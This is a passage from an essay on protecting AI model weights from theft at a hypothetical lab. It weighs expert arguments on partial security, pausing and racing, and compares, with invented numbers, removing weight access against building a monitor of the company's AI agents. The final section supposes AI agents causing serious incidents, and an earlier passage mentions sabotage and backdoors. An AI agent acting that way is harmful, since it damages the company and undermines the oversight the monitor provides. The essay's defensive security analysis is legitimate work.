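In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), a compilation of earlier podcast interviews, Holden Karnofsky argues that small security improvements are worthwhile because security is not all-or-nothing. Improved security may not stop a state from stealing a model, but it makes the theft more expensive, riskier and slower. By the time the theft succeeds, the company may have a better model. A difficult operation can also fail, perhaps several times. Even a state that can steal a model may not be able to do it unnoticed, which matters if other governments are prepared to punish the theft.

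This argument depends on the company using the extra months well, and on somebody noticing the theft and responding. An indifferent company may do neither. Karnofsky also assumes that a state cannot already steal the weights in a week without anyone noticing. He doubts that security is that poor in general, but it might be at some companies. Before the ten put their measures in place, the invented company had copies of the weights that nobody could explain and left an alert unopened all weekend. At a company like that, an inventory and somebody to read the alerts could determine whether a theft is noticed.

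A further assumption is that the state doesn't steal an equally good model from someone else. If three companies have similar models and the ten make their company's slightly harder to steal, the state may steal one of the other two instead. Their company benefits, but the world is hardly any safer. Delay is worth much more if their company has the best model, because the state then has to settle for a worse one.

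Brundage suggests the stricter test of whether stealing the weights would cost much more than recreating them. He half-jokingly calls people "security doomers" if they think AI companies can't stop state attackers, or that trying would slow research too much to be worth it. He considers their view reasonable but rejects it. Companies routinely protect root keys, which underpin secure connections across the internet, even though the keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief and billions of people depend on them. As with weights, very few people need to handle them directly.

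The ten's measures would fail Brundage's test against a state. RAND assumes a standard state operation has a budget of at most $10 million, while GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. The test also gets harder to pass as models become more expensive. Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost about $1 billion, and a state might be willing to spend that much to steal a model that cost several billion to develop. But a few inexpensive controls could well be enough against a freelance hacker with $10,000.

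Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has since become less sure that protecting weights is the best use of a security team's time. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he has a better sense of how hard it is to stop the strongest attackers. He sees no plausible way for Anthropic to stop them within about two years unless it pauses development or slows down almost as much. He thinks Anthropic's egress limits were "a pretty good bet" but worries that the company neglected the "unsexy" side of security, meaning many small fixes that each help against several threats. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he wanted security teams to work on preventing sabotage and backdoors as well as theft.

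This is a reason for the ten to choose measures carefully, but not to give up. Karnofsky wants companies to get as much risk reduction as they can for each "unit of business pain", which is close to how the ten already have to choose. Hardware keys, expiring access and separate identities for AI agents protect code, customer data and training runs as well as weights. If the ten have to drop a measure, it should probably be one that protects only the weights, such as a decoy model.

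### Theft and the ability to pause

A company that discovers a serious problem with its newest model may want to pause and fix it. It can do this without being overtaken for roughly as long as its lead over competitors lasts, and theft can end that lead overnight. AI Lab Watch argues that if thieves can immediately steal an AI that greatly speeds up research, its developer can't give safety much priority without falling behind. Ladish similarly worries about a company holding back a powerful model while a thief takes the model and the source code and continues without the same caution.

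Suppose a company with a six-month lead pauses to work on safety, and a state has a 20% chance of stealing its model in any given month. On average, the company would have about 3.7 months before the theft or the end of its lead. Halving the monthly chance to 10% would give it 4.7 months. The ten are unlikely to halve it, but if they lowered it from 20% to 18%, the company would gain about five days. Even five days might be valuable once the company has AI systems of roughly human ability, because Karnofsky thinks a few months with such systems could produce millions of person-years of work.

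Bad security can also mean that a leading company loses less by slowing down, up to a point. If a foreign rival progresses mainly by copying stolen models, it will slow down whenever the leader does, so the leader gives up very little by slowing to the speed at which the rival could advance on its own. This works only if other domestic companies slow down too, since they would otherwise overtake the leader. The leader also can't stop completely for long, because the rival can still make some progress without stealing. A company with good security has more choice about when to use up its lead.

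A rival can also shorten a lead by stealing algorithmic insights, and executives who give security little attention are probably not planning a pause. For the ten, the benefit depends on the executives changing their minds or a government ordering a pause.

### If the leaders change their minds

Executives sometimes start to care about security suddenly, as OpenAI's reportedly did after DeepSeek released a competing model. But AI Lab Watch, drawing on conversations with security specialists, estimates that reaching SL5 takes at least a couple of years and would be prohibitively expensive to speed up.

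Some of the ten's work would give the company a head start on stronger protection. The company has to find every copy of its weights before it can move them into an isolated network, and it has to know which researchers use the files, and for what, before it can give them a restricted interface. Other work, such as the software cap on outgoing data, would be less useful later, although the measurements behind it would still help.

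AI Lab Watch also suggests that companies focus on security work that AI won't speed up much, or that would let them automate other work later. An AI agent may soon be able to write an alert program in an hour, but it will have more trouble persuading a storage team to stop giving every new researcher access to the weights. The ten might therefore spend less time writing software and more time reaching agreements with system owners that a future security team could build on.

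### Could better security do harm?

**It might encourage a race.** If anyone could steal any model, Peter Jordan writes in an online forum, nobody would make money from training one, so few would invest in it. If nobody could steal a model, the first company or country to build a sufficiently powerful AI could dominate everyone else, so companies and countries would all have a strong reason to race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* applies this to rival states, arguing that better security makes winning more valuable for the state that has it and losing worse for its rivals.

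Jordan also points out that if the argument were right, investors would avoid companies whose models a state could steal, but OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. Karnofsky suggests that many people in AI don't believe in the dangers, or don't care about them, and want to win regardless. A few expired permissions at one company won't change their minds. The objection is stronger against a national program to bring every developer to SL5.

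The ten have reason to protect the weights even if they suspect that their own employer shouldn't be in the lead, because a theft would leave the company with its model and give someone else a copy. Ladish expects a thief who is behind in a race to be tempted to remove safeguards to go faster, so there could then be two careless developers instead of one.

This reply is less convincing to someone who mainly fears that the company's leaders will use an unmatched model to seize power, because a second copy might limit what the leaders could do. Even then, leaving the weights exposed would let the most capable thief decide who gets the copy. The ten would do better to choose controls that also apply to executives, such as two-person approval. If they believe the company is so dangerous that its lead shouldn't be protected, they should consider whether to keep working there.

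**Partial protection might make outside scrutiny harder.** A company can use security as an excuse to refuse access to independent researchers, and it might also use its logs against whistleblowers. But outsiders can learn a great deal about a model without having a copy. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes an arrangement in which research is open while the weights are locked away even from the company's own researchers. An interface that makes the weights hard to copy could also give outside testers much deeper access than ordinary customers have, and a company with one would have less excuse to turn testers away.

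The conflict is harder to avoid when a company restricts ideas instead of files, because outsiders need to know how the company trained a model before they can judge whether the training was safe. This is another reason for the ten to limit their proposals mostly to the weights.

**It might give false assurance.** In the same compilation, the interviewer Rob Wiblin suggested that making theft more expensive might only provide "false comfort" if a state could still afford it. Karnofsky replied that if a company hired many excellent security people and they all said the model wasn't safe, everyone would probably feel less secure than they do now.

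That is a good answer if the security people are free to say so and executives listen. At an indifferent company, an executive might tell investors about the new alerts without mentioning that nobody answers them at night. Unless the ten keep reporting what is missing, their work could do harm by making the company confident enough to put a more dangerous model on the same servers.

### Ten engineer-weeks

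Suppose the ten can spend ten engineer-weeks either on removing access to the weights or on building a monitor that reviews what the company's AI agents have done. Rohin Shah, who was otherwise skeptical of such projects, thought this kind of monitoring might be feasible. All the numbers below are invented, with harm measured in points.

Criminals, rivals and employees together have an 8% chance of stealing the weights in a year, which would do 100 points of harm. States have a 10% chance, and their theft would do 300 points of harm. Removing access lowers the first risk by a quarter, to 6%, and the risk from states by only a twentieth, to 9.5%. The expected benefit is 2% of 100 plus 0.5% of 300, or 3.5 points of harm avoided a year.

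The company's AI agents have a 5% chance of causing a serious incident in a year, and such an incident would do 500 points of harm. A working monitor would lower that chance to 4%, reducing expected harm by 5 points. But the project has only a 50% chance of producing a working monitor, so its expected benefit is 2.5 points.

| What changes in the estimates | Removing access | Monitoring agents |
|---|---|---|
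| Nothing | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Only theft by states does any harm | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Removing access does nothing to hinder states | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Removing access lowers states' chances by a tenth | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| The monitor is certain to work | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Only theft by states does any harm, and the prospect of theft halves the monitor's value | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The skeptical colleague is right if only theft by states matters, but is narrowly wrong again if theft also makes the monitor half as useful, as it might on Hobbhahn's argument. The result also depends heavily on whether the monitor works. On the original estimates, the monitor beats removing access if its chance of working is above 70%. Removing access comes out ahead if it lowers states' chances of theft by as little as 2%. Halving the overall chance of theft by a state still leaves removing access slightly ahead, at 2.75 points.

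The table leaves out goodwill, which could favor the monitor if removing access annoys researchers. It also assumes that all ten weeks go to one project. The first two weeks of removing access would deal with the old project group and the shared account, and might bring 60% of the benefit, or 2.1 points. If the other eight weeks went to the monitor and brought 80% of its benefit, they would add 2 points, for a total of 4.1, which is more than either project would bring in ten weeks. After the first two weeks, another week on access would add less than 0.2 points, while a week on the monitor would add 0.25, so the ten should switch once they have removed the access that nobody needs.
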